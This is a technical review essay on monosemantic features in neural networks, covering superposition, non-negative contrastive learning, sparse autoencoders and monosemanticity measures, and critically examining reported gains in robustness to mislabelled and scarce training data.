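# Does training for monosemantic features help with noisy labels and scarce fine-tuning data?

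## What monosemantic features are and what they were said to improve

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, then computes another list from the first, and so on, layer by layer, until it produces an answer. A position in one of these lists is monosemantic when its number responds to one concept, such as dogs, and polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers first wanted monosemantic networks because people can read them more easily. In 2024 and 2025, two papers also reported practical benefits. Networks pushed towards monosemanticity seemed to perform better when trained with wrong labels or small training sets, to keep more of their safety training, and to respond better to training on human preferences.

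### Concepts that share a dimension

A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers it computes there. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the unit that computes the number at that position is a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". It counts a neuron as polysemantic when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its activation alters the network's behaviour with respect to both. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

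The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Barez and colleagues use it for any geometric structure in the space of representations, often a direction, that tracks a concept and influences what the network does. Other authors use it for the representation itself. Most work on robustness concerns single dimensions, so in that work a monosemantic feature is a dimension that responds to one concept.

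The best-known explanation for why a network mixes concepts is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They gave a network five artificial concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

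The simplest way for two concepts to share a dimension is with opposite signs. Let *x*₁ be the strength of "dog" in an image and *x*₂ the strength of "violin", both between 0 and 1, and let a single dimension store *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* means a dog and a negative *h* a violin. The next layer can separate them with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU(*h*) gives the dog and ReLU(−*h*) the violin. This fails when both are present, because a strong dog (0.9) beside a clear violin (0.6) gives 0.3, the same value as a faint dog alone. But if each concept appears independently in one image in a hundred, both appear in only one image in ten thousand, so the network can store two concepts in one dimension and the ambiguity is rare. A monosemantic dimension would store *x*₁ alone. Its value would never be ambiguous, but the network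 would lose the violin information unless another dimension stored it.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large networks. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough dimensions for every concept.

### Training in stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The network learns a general-purpose representation from material without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text or by matching two altered copies of the same photograph. Engineers then adapt this representation to a task in one of several ways.

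Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its representations. For each class, the classifier has one weight per dimension. It multiplies each weight by the representation's value in that dimension, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. It can use only information that pretraining put into the representation and that a weighted sum can extract.

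Full fine-tuning trains the network's weights along with the new classifier. With enough labelled data, it usually gives higher accuracy than a linear probe. However, it adjusts far more parameters and can overwrite what the network learned earlier.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which is common with language models, trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It keeps each large weight matrix *W* fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, training only *B* and *A*. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, the thin matrices hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

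Preference tuning teaches a language model which answers people prefer. Each training example is a prompt with a better and a worse answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

### Why wrong labels resemble scarce labels

Experimenters usually simulate labelling errors with symmetric label noise. They replace each training label with a random other class with a fixed probability η, the noise rate, and test on correct labels. With 100 classes and η = 0.9, about 10% of the labels stay correct and each of the 99 wrong classes receives about 0.9%. The correct class is still 11 times as common as any single wrong one, so a classifier can learn from the data. At η = 0.99, every class is equally likely and the labels carry no information about the correct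 class. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) instead draws the random label from all the classes, including the correct one, so a rate of 0.9 with 100 classes would leave 10.9% of the labels correct.

Overfitting occurs when a classifier fits patterns that hold in its training sample by chance but fail elsewhere. A linear classifier on a 2,048-dimensional representation can reproduce any labelling of up to 2,049 examples, right or wrong, unless the examples happen to be arranged in some special way. When there are few labels, a red curtain may appear in most of the violin pictures, and the classifier puts weight on red. When some labels are wrong, such as a few dogs labelled "violin", the classifier puts weight on whatever distinguishes those particular dogs.

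Noisy labels and scarce data are closely related problems, as a simple classifier shows. Suppose the classifier averages the representations of all training examples with a given label and assigns a new image to the nearest average. Under symmetric noise at rate η, with *K* classes of equal size, every class average moves towards the overall average, and the distance between class averages is multiplied by 1 − η*K*/(*K* − 1). For *K* = 100 and η = 0.9, this factor is 1 − 0.909 = 0.091, or one eleventh. The random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so the classifier needs at least 11² = 121 times as many examples to restore the original ratio of signal to error. For this classifier, 90% label noise is as harmful as discarding more than 99% of a clean training set.

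Anything that stops a classifier from fitting its sample too closely may help with both noisy labels and scarce fine-tuning data. The usual method is L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the classifier's weights. It does not involve concepts, and it is the obvious alternative explanation for any robustness attributed to monosemanticity.

### The belief that monosemanticity costs accuracy

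The claims of better robustness went against a common belief that monosemantic features are easier to interpret but worse for performance. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set out to challenge this belief and traces it to three papers. Each paper found a drawback, but none found that a classifier trained on monosemantic features was less accurate.

In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, a penalty on activations removed superposition but raised the training loss. They expected a "large performance cost" in real networks, because a network without superposition needs more neurons to represent the same concepts. They limited this argument to networks with a fixed number of neurons. They thought it much less clear that superposition is the best arrangement when computation is the scarce resource, since a network could have many more neurons and run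 only a few of them on each input.

The other two papers measured what is lost when a sparse autoencoder copies a model's representation imperfectly. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a representation from a code in which few units are active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that sparser codes gave worse copies. When they replaced one layer's representation in the small language model Pythia-70M with its copy, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model is. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made the same kind of replacement in GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million units. The altered model predicted text about as well as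 a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

These losses are large, but they occur when a network has to run on an imperfect reconstruction of its own representation. A classifier trained directly on the sparse code doesn't need that reconstruction. On 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, Gao and colleagues even found that the autoencoder's best single unit did better than the best single dimension of the original representation, although the autoencoder had far more units to choose from.

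Later work has narrowed the belief to a claim about model size. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights fixed at zero. At a given total size, more zeros made the models easier to interpret but less capable, while larger models improved this tradeoff. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and let only eight neurons per layer fire at a time. They then had another model describe each neuron and use the description to guess when the neuron would fire. The guesses were right 87% of the time, against 61% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 50% for chance. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one, so the drawback that Elhage and colleagues foresaw is real, but a designer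 can accept a wider model instead of worse predictions.

### Four claims and three questions

The claims of 2024 and 2025 go further than saying that the cost is affordable. They say that monosemantic features make a network better at certain tasks:

- *Resistance to wrong labels.* An image classifier loses less accuracy to mislabelled training data when it works from monosemantic features.
- *Learning from few examples.* An image network fine-tuned on a fraction of the usual training set classifies new images better if its features stay monosemantic during fine-tuning.
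- *Safer low-rank fine-tuning.* A chat model with safety training gives fewer harmful answers after LoRA fine-tuning on an unrelated task if the low-rank update is sparse.
- *Better preference tuning.* A language model gains more from DPO when an added penalty discourages its representations from being correlated.

Zhang and colleagues are the main source for the first three. The fourth comes from *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to an earlier proposal that language models improve when training suppresses monosemanticity. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still described that dispute as unsettled.

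Each claim combines three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether accuracy rose or, for the language models, whether a safety or preference score rose. Either gain must appear on fresh test data and over a baseline tuned as carefully as the method, since beating a badly regularised classifier shows little.

To check whether monosemanticity rose in image networks, Zhang and colleagues measured semantic consistency, the share of the inputs activating a dimension that belong to their most frequent class. For language models, both groups used proxies instead, such as the proportion of zeros among the activations or the lack of correlation between representations. A proxy can improve even if monosemanticity does not. Korznikov and colleagues point to an earlier network design that made neurons less active on average. Its designers warned that lower activity can hide polysemantic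 neurons without removing them.

Whether the rise in monosemanticity caused the rise in accuracy is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because every method changes several things at once. For example, a ReLU on the representation makes dimensions more monosemantic, but it also sets many values to zero, which leaves the classifier fewer nonzero values with which to fit chance patterns in the training data. Zhang and colleagues describe monosemantic fine-tuning as an effective regulariser. If L2 regularisation alone gave the same gain in accuracy, the monosemantic features would be a by-product.

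A network can become more monosemantic without any change in its predictions. The method of Bağcı and colleagues splits a polysemantic neuron into several purer ones whose activations add up exactly to the original neuron's. Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the network makes the same predictions, including the same mistakes.

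## Producing monosemantic features and measuring them

To compare monosemantic with ordinary image features, Zhang and colleagues produced both kinds from similar networks, using two methods to make features more monosemantic. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) changes pretraining so that the network's own dimensions become more monosemantic. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the pretrained network unchanged and converts its representation into a more monosemantic one. Both methods raise semantic consistency, which Zhang and colleagues used to check for monosemanticity, but part of the increase comes from how rarely the dimensions are active, regardless of what they respond to.

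### Contrastive learning without negative values

Contrastive learning needs no labels. The training program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and adjusts the network so that the two copies get similar representations while copies of other photographs get different ones. The similarity of two representations is their dot product: multiply them dimension by dimension and add up the results. For an image *x*, its partner *x*⁺ and copies *x*₁⁻, *x*₂⁻, … of other photographs, the usual loss is

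−log [ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)) / ( exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*ᵢ⁻)) ) ]

where *f*(*x*) is the representation of *x*. With two other photographs, a similarity of 2 to the partner and 0 to the others gives a loss of 0.24. If all three similarities are 2, the loss is 1.10.

This loss depends only on dot products, which don't change when all representations are rotated together. Suppose a network represents a dog as (1, 0) and a violin as (0, 1). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The loss is the same, but both dimensions are now nonzero for both concepts. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that every objective built only on such pairwise similarities has this symmetry. The ordinary contrastive loss therefore doesn't favor representations whose dimensions line up with concepts.

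Their remedy is to put a ReLU on the network's output and leave the rest of the training unchanged. A ReLU can't output negative values, so the rotated solution, which contains −0.71, is no longer possible. The ReLU also leads to many zeros. Without it, two images with the representations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0 even though both use both dimensions. When no value is negative, the terms can't cancel, so the dot product is zero only if each dimension is zero for at least one of the two images. Training pushes unrelated images towards low similarity, so they end up with few active dimensions in common.

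NCL takes its name from non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that became known in 1999 for splitting pictures of faces into parts. Imagine a huge table *Ā* with a row and a column for every possible altered copy of every photograph. The entry for *x* and *x*′ is *P*(*x*, *x*′)/√(*P*(*x*)*P*(*x*′)), where *P*(*x*, *x*′) is the probability that the two occur as partners. Factorising the table means approximating it by *FF*ᵀ, where *F* has one short row per image. If the row for *x* is √*P*(*x*) times *f*(*x*), multiplying out the squared error gives

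‖*Ā* − *FF*ᵀ‖² = constant − 2 E[*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)] + E[(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁻))²]

The last two terms are the spectral contrastive loss, which is closely related to the loss above. Minimising it is equivalent to factorising the table, and the ReLU makes the factorisation non-negative. This equivalence is exact only for the spectral loss, but most of the experiments use the usual loss, with representations scaled to equal length.

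Wang and colleagues also derive what an ideal NCL network would learn. They assume that images fall into hidden classes, that two partners are independent draws from the same hidden class, and that there are as many dimensions as hidden classes. The loss is then lowest when dimension *j* equals *P*(*c*ⱼ|*x*)/√*P*(*c*ⱼ), the probability that image *x* belongs to hidden class *j*, divided by the square root of that class's overall probability. If each hidden class has at least one image that belongs to it alone, this is the only solution, except that the dimensions can be in any order, and every dimension is monosemantic.

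The assumption about partners is hard to accept, because two crops of one photograph have far more in common than two photographs of dogs. Wang and colleagues answer that hidden classes can be finer than labelled ones, even one per photograph. But in that extreme case the ideal network would have a dimension for each photograph, which is not what people mean by a concept. The theory fits the results better when the assumption holds. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues chose partners from the same labelled class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the activity concentrated in ten dimensions.

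### What the ReLU changed

In the standard version of the experiment, about 90% of an NCL network's dimensions were zero for any given image, while an ordinary contrastive network had practically no zeros. The NCL network's dimensions were also less correlated with one another, a property that later work on preference tuning uses as a proxy for monosemanticity. In one network, 86 of the 512 dimensions were zero for every image.

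Wang and colleagues compared NCL's ReLU with L1 regularisation, the classic way to make features sparse, which penalises their absolute size. On CIFAR-10 with the spectral loss, NCL produced 69.65% zeros and a linear-probe accuracy of 88.6%. The L1 penalty produced 0.03% zeros and an accuracy of 87.2%, and the unpenalised baseline reached 88.0%. The difference in zeros overstates the case for NCL, because gradient training with an L1 penalty shrinks values without making them exactly zero, and they counted only values below 0.00001 as zeros.

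A different test suggests that only some of the dimensions became purer. It estimates how much information about an image each dimension holds that the others don't. On ImageNet-100, which contains larger photographs in 100 classes, the average rose from 0.69 to 3.87 for the best 100 dimensions but only from 0.47 to 0.48 for all dimensions. The useful dimensions were easy to find. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the 2,048 dimensions with the highest average activation, linear-probe accuracy stayed at 68.9%, whereas a random quarter gave 64.3%. In the ordinary network, it hardly mattered which quarter they kept (66.5% and 66.2%, against 66.8% for all dimensions).

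For accuracy on clean labels, the choice of layer matters. The networks in these experiments have two parts, a backbone (here ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers) and a small network on top of it, the projector. The ReLU sits at the end of the projector, and Wang and colleagues measured sparsity and purity there. But most researchers throw the projector away after pretraining, because the backbone's output usually works better for classification, and Wang and colleagues did the same for their main comparison:

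| Accuracy on clean labels (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ordinary | 87.6 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Linear probe, NCL | 87.8 | 59.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary | 92.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
| Fine-tuned, NCL | 92.6 | 73.0 | 79.2 |

NCL is slightly more accurate throughout, so it does no harm on clean labels. But the classifier used backbone features, which the ReLU affects only indirectly, rather than the dimensions that became purer. These accuracies therefore can't show that purer dimensions make a better classifier.

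### A sparse code for a frozen network

An SAE starts from the representation *f*(*x*) of an ordinary contrastive network whose weights no longer change. The encoder subtracts a learned offset *b* and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one number for each unit of the code. The top-K step then keeps the *K* largest numbers and sets the others to zero:

*z*(*x*) = topK(*W*ₑₙ꜀(*f*(*x*) − *b*))

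With *K* = 2, for example, the numbers (0.1, 3.0, −0.4, 1.2, 0.7) become (0, 3.0, 0, 1.2, 0). From this code, a decoder computes a copy of the original representation, *W*_dec *z*(*x*) + *b*, and training minimises the squared difference between the two. Each unit contributes one fixed pattern to the copy. Since only *K* patterns can be used for each image, the copies are best when the patterns recur in many images. Zhang and colleagues trained their linear classifiers on the code *z*(*x*), not on the copy.

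The SAE's code had 2,048 units, of which 256 were active for each image. Its input also had 2,048 dimensions. ResNet-18 outputs 512 numbers and the projector outputs 2,048, so the SAE must have taken the projector's output as its input.

Zhang and colleagues used an SAE whose code was no wider than its input, which is an odd choice. SAEs are usually trained to address superposition. If a representation holds more concepts than it has dimensions, the code needs extra units to give each concept its own. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) used image codes two to eight times as wide as the input, with 10 to 64 active units. In language models, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) found that larger SAEs consistently separated concepts better. Zhang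 and colleagues' SAE could make the representation sparser, but it had no extra units to separate superposed concepts. A wider one might have done better or worse on their robustness tests.

### Semantic consistency

Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, spell out the formula behind semantic consistency. A dimension counts as active on an image when its absolute value exceeds 0.00001. If *S*ⱼ is the set of images on which dimension *j* is active, then

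consistency of *j* = (number of images in *S*ⱼ from the most frequent class) / (number of images in *S*ⱼ)

and the final score is the average over all dimensions that are active on at least one image. Take a test set of 10 dogs, 10 violins and 10 oceans. A dimension active on 8 dogs, 1 violin and 1 ocean has a consistency of 8/10, or 80%.

Zhang and colleagues give their values without a unit, but a value such as 12.3 must be a percentage, because Wang and colleagues, who introduced the measure, define it as a proportion, which can't exceed 1. Later results from Cui and colleagues confirm this, since their ordinary features score exactly 10.00 with 10 classes and 1.00 with 100.

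| Semantic consistency (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: ordinary | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues: SAE | – | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues: NCL | – | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Cui and colleagues: ordinary | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cui and colleagues: NCL | 53.8 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| Cui and colleagues: gated NCL | 56.5 | 22.0 | 36.1 |

The "monosemantic" features are still very mixed, at least when classes are used as a proxy for concepts. On ImageNet-100, the most common class makes up on average only about one in eight of the images that activate an NCL dimension, and one in fourteen for an SAE dimension. Some of these dimensions may be purer than they look, because a concept can be broader than a class. For example, a perfect dog detector scores 10% if the dataset divides dogs into ten equally common breeds.

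The value of 1.0 for ordinary features is less informative than it seems, because with 100 equally common classes, a dimension that is active on every image scores 1% whatever it encodes. The numbers in an ordinary representation are almost never exactly zero, so nearly all of its dimensions count as always active. In the toy test set, a dimension with the value 5 on every dog and 0.01 on everything else would detect dogs perfectly, but it would be active on all 30 images and score only 10/30, or 33%. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU would change its values to 4 on dogs and 0 elsewhere, raising the score to 100%. A linear classifier could separate the dogs from the other images equally well with either version.

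Sparsity also limits how high a score can go. If a dimension is active on a share *p* of the images and each class makes up 1% of them, its consistency can be at most 1%/*p*. The SAE has 256 of 2,048 units active per image, so an average unit is active on 12.5% of images. If all units were active equally often, the highest possible score would be 1%/0.125 = 8%, and the SAE scored 7.2%. In practice, some units are rarely active, and these can score much higher. A dimension active on only five images scores at least 20%, even if all five belong to different classes. A few such dimensions can raise the average considerably, and Wang and colleagues report that many NCL dimensions respond to only a few examples.

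For a sparse code, chance is therefore higher than 1%. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, 100 per class. A dimension that fired at random on one image in eight would be active on 1,250 of them, about 12.5 per class. The largest of the 100 class counts would be about 21 by luck, or 1.7% of the 1,250. The SAE's 3.1% on CIFAR-100 is above that, so its units do reflect something about the classes, but the margin is much smaller than it would be over 1.0%.

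Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because they depend on training settings. When Cui and colleagues trained NCL on ImageNet-100, its consistency rose steadily from 6.7% to 17.6% as they increased the number of dimensions from 256 to 4,096. On CIFAR-100, consistency rose from 9.9% to 20.0% when the number of images per training step increased from 256 to 4,096.

### Features that several classes share

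Cui and colleagues argue that NCL has its own flaw when photographs contain several things at once. For example, one photograph might show a bird and another a plane, both against a blue sky. Training makes two copies of the bird photograph more similar, which raises the "sky" dimension, but it also makes the bird and plane photographs less similar, which lowers it. An ordinary network can offset the shared sky with negative products in other dimensions, but an NCL network can't because it has no negative values. According to Cui and colleagues, the two pressures roughly cancel on average but vary a lot from one training step to the next, so the dimension never settles on a clear meaning.

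They conclude from this that a shared feature should count for less the more common it is. When two images share a hidden class *c*, its contribution to their similarity should be *P*(*c*|*x*)*P*(*c*|*x*′)/*P*(*c*). However, multiplying out the ideal NCL solution of Wang and colleagues gives exactly this expression, because each representation already contains a factor of 1/√*P*(*c*). Any conflict must therefore come from differences between real training and the ideal.

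Their fix, BayesNCL, adds a small network that selects which dimensions to switch off for each image before the loss compares it with others. A penalty keeps the share of dimensions left on near a chosen value. This greatly increased measured monosemanticity but barely changed accuracy on clean labels. On ImageNet-100, consistency rose from 14.9% to 36.1%, while linear-probe accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 70.4%. On CIFAR-100, consistency more than doubled and accuracy stayed at 60.7%. The features also retained background information, since a linear classifier could identify the background of bird photographs with 93.4% accuracy, against 93.3% for NCL.

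The evidence for the conflict is mixed. During NCL training on CIFAR-100, dimensions that were active more often had more variable gradients (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.82), as the theory predicts. They also had lower semantic consistency (−0.86 to −0.91), but the limit of 1%/*p* would produce a negative correlation even without a conflict. In BayesNCL, which is supposed to remove the conflict, the correlation between activity and consistency was about as strong (−0.79 to −0.95). The correlation between activity and gradient variance did weaken, but it had risen back to 0.56 by the last measurement, compared with 0.74 for NCL.

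### Measures that do not count classes

Several newer measures avoid the problem with always-active dimensions. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Feature Monosemanticity Score for language models. Computing it requires texts labelled for a concept, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. The procedure first finds the single unit, with the best cut-off value, that predicts the label most accurately, with accuracy *a*. It then removes that unit and finds the next best, with accuracy *a*′. The "local" part of the score is 2(*a* − *a*′), which is high if no other unit predicts the label nearly as well as the first. The "global" part is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding further units, which is high if adding them improves accuracy little. The full score is *a* times the average of the two parts.

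Because the procedure chooses its own cut-off, the dog dimension with values of 5 and 0.01 gets a perfect score if no other dimension detects dogs. But if two dimensions both detect dogs perfectly, removing one changes nothing, so the local part is 0 and each scores 1 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Semantic consistency would give each of them 100%.

The score can also be well above 0 when no unit carries any information about the concept. If half the texts contain the concept, *a* is 0.5, the local part is 0, and the global part is 1 because extra units don't help either, which gives a score of 0.25. The project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* reports an average of 0.27 for an ordinary SAE and 0.52 for one trained with the concept labels. The 0.27 doesn't mean that the ordinary SAE is a quarter of the way to monosemanticity, though its units may still predict the concepts to some extent,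 because redundancy lowers the score.

Fereidouni and colleagues compare the whole distribution of a neuron's values across concepts and give a high score when the distributions overlap little. This score also handles the dog dimension correctly. But a neuron with the value 1 on dogs, 2 on violins and 3 on oceans would also score very high, although it is polysemantic under the usual definition.

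Both measures need concept labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) avoid labels by measuring how similar the images that activate a neuron are to one another. They compute similarity with a separate image network and give more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly. The score depends on which network is used. Filus and Pokuciński found that two random images have an average similarity of 0.52 with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3. A neuron that fired at random would get roughly those scores.

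Filus and Pokuciński's measure, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, is named after a psychologist's model of similarity and uses only the SAE. It represents each image as the set of units that activate above their average. To score a unit, it takes many pairs of images that activate that unit, divides the number of units both images activate by the number that either activates, and averages the results. For example, if one photograph activates units for beak, wings, feathers and sky, and another activates units for beak, wings, feathers and grass, they share three of five units, which gives 0.6. A unit that responded only to sky would probably still score low, because sky appears with birds, planes and buildings.

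None of these measures tests what a dimension does inside the network. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that calling a unit monosemantic means that it corresponds to a single variable that affects the model's computation, and that splitting it further would not improve the explanation. By the paper's definition, other criteria are at best evidence, so high semantic consistency makes it more likely that a dimension is monosemantic but doesn't prove it.

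Filus and Pokuciński tested whether their scores predict the effect of an intervention, but they intervened on a classifier rather than on the image network. For each of three image networks, they trained linear classifiers on 18 SAE codes and deleted the most important unit for a class. Accuracy on that class fell more for codes with higher Tversky scores (correlations between 0.72 and 0.84), which means the classifier relied more on single units in those codes.

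In the same experiment, the codes lowered accuracy on clean labels. Among codes with a fixed number of active units per image, those with 10 had the highest Tversky scores. For CLIP, a linear classifier was 89.8% accurate on the original representation, 87% to 88% on codes with 64 active units, and 56% to 72% on codes with 10.

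## Training a linear classifier on mislabelled data

Zhang and colleagues' largest reported accuracy gain came from linear probing with wrong labels. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, a linear classifier on NCL features identified 48.1% of the test photographs correctly, against 34.5% for one on ordinary features. That gap is too large to be luck. But if they trained the classifier by ordinary gradient descent, the match between dimensions and concepts can't have caused the gap, because such a classifier would make the same predictions if the features were rotated so that all the concepts were mixed together. A more likely cause is that the classifier on ordinary features overfitted more, and the experiment did little to rule this out.

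### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). The ordinary networks used SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning. The NCL networks used the same settings plus a ReLU, and the SAE turned an ordinary network's output into a sparse code. They froze the networks, changed a share of the training labels to other classes at random, and trained a linear classifier for 50 epochs. The test labels were all correct.

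| Accuracy (%) by noise rate | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 54.6 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, SAE | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100, NCL | 52.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 66.8 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-100, SAE | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-100, NCL | 66.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 48.1 |

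They report margins of error of 0.1 to 0.4 points, but don't say whether they repeated the pretraining or only the training of the classifier.

Most of the benefit appears only when nearly all labels are wrong. At noise rates of 10% and 30%, NCL's lead was between 0.6 and 3.7 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues tested noise rates from 0% to 90% in 10-point steps. On CIFAR-100, NCL's lead was at most 3.0 points at noise rates up to 80%, then rose to 9.2 at 90%. On ImageNet-100 it grew more steadily, from 2.3 points at 10% noise to 5.9 at 50% and 13.7 at 90%. The published text still gives the gains as 13.7 and 9.2 points, although its table now lists 13.6 and 9.6.

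One pattern in the results favours the monosemantic explanation. At 90% noise, features with higher semantic consistency mostly gained more, although SAE features on ImageNet-100 gained more than the slightly purer NCL features on CIFAR-100:

| | Semantic consistency (%) | Gain at 90% noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SAE | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-100, SAE | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100, NCL | 8.2 | 9.6 |
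| ImageNet-100, NCL | 12.3 | 13.6 |

Sparsity alone doesn't explain this, since the SAE kept 256 of its 2,048 units active on both datasets. But these are only four results, and the datasets left different amounts of room for improvement. The classifier on ordinary features lost 32 points to label noise on ImageNet-100 and 19 on CIFAR-100.

The SAE computes its code from the ordinary representation, so it can't add information about the photograph. Given the SAE result on ImageNet-100, the ordinary representation must therefore contain enough information to reach 45.7% with these noisy labels. The encoder isn't linear, so a linear classifier might not be able to extract all of that information directly. Still, the result suggests that the problem lay in how the classifier used the ordinary features.

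Which layer the classifier used also matters, because the ReLU acts on the projector's output and affects the backbone only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier on top of the frozen backbone, but their accuracies suggest that it used the projector's output. With ordinary features and clean labels, Wang and colleagues had measured 66.8% on ImageNet-100 from the projector and 68.7% from the backbone, and 53.6% and 58.6% on CIFAR-100. The new experiment's 66.8% and 54.6% are much closer to the projector's values. If the classifier did use the projector's output, it worked with the purer dimensions, which makes this a more direct test than the earlier comparison on clean labels. But the baseline was then not the representation most people would choose, since the backbone's output usually gives higher accuracy.

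The linear classifier also lost less accuracy with the same monosemantic features when Zhang and colleagues trained it on clean labels and altered the test photographs, but the gains were smaller than with mislabelled data.

### Learning from 90% noise

A linear classifier can get nearly half its predictions right when nine in ten training labels are wrong, because the correct label is 11 times as common as any single wrong one. For example, of the 500 training photographs of wolves in CIFAR-100, about 50 keep the label "wolf" and four or five get each of the other labels.

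The same holds for individual photographs. Let *p* be the probability that a photograph belongs to class *k*, judging from its content. With *K* classes and noise rate η, the probability that its noisy label is *k* is

(1 − η)*p* + (1 − *p*)η/(*K* − 1) = η/(*K* − 1) + [1 − η*K*/(*K* − 1)]*p*

For *K* = 100 and η = 0.9, this is 0.009 + 0.091*p*, which rises with *p*, so the most probable class is the same under noisy and clean labels. This holds for any noise rate below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 99% here. With unlimited data, a classifier flexible enough to learn these probabilities would therefore make the same predictions whether it was trained on noisy or clean labels.

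Real training sets are limited, and label noise makes them effectively much smaller. For a classifier that assigns each photograph to the nearest class average, 90% noise with 100 classes raises the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 121, so 500 noisy labels per class are about as useful as four clean ones. A linear classifier with 2,048 dimensions and 100 classes has 204,800 weights, about four for every training photograph in CIFAR-100, so it can easily fit accidental patterns.

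Training accuracy makes this kind of overfitting easy to detect. A classifier that always predicted the true class would match only about 10% of the noisy training labels, so training accuracy much above 10% means that it has memorised errors. Zhang and colleagues report training accuracy for some of their fine-tuning experiments but not for this one, where it would have shown directly whether the classifier on ordinary features overfitted more than the others.

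### Signs of an untuned classifier

Oddly, NCL's classifier was more accurate on CIFAR-100 when trained with 10% of the labels wrong (54.2%) than with none wrong (52.8%). The 1.4-point difference is several times the margin of error. The earlier version of the paper shows the same pattern, with accuracies of 52.8% for clean labels, 53.9% at 10% noise and 53.5% at 20%.

Random label errors add no information about the classes, but they can act as a crude regulariser. With clean labels, a classifier can often keep lowering its training loss by increasing its weights, which makes its correct predictions more confident. When some labels are wrong, very confident predictions that disagree with them add a lot to the loss, so the weights stay smaller. If that explains the improvement, the classifier trained on clean labels had too little regularisation, and an L2 penalty could have kept its weights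 small without corrupting any labels.

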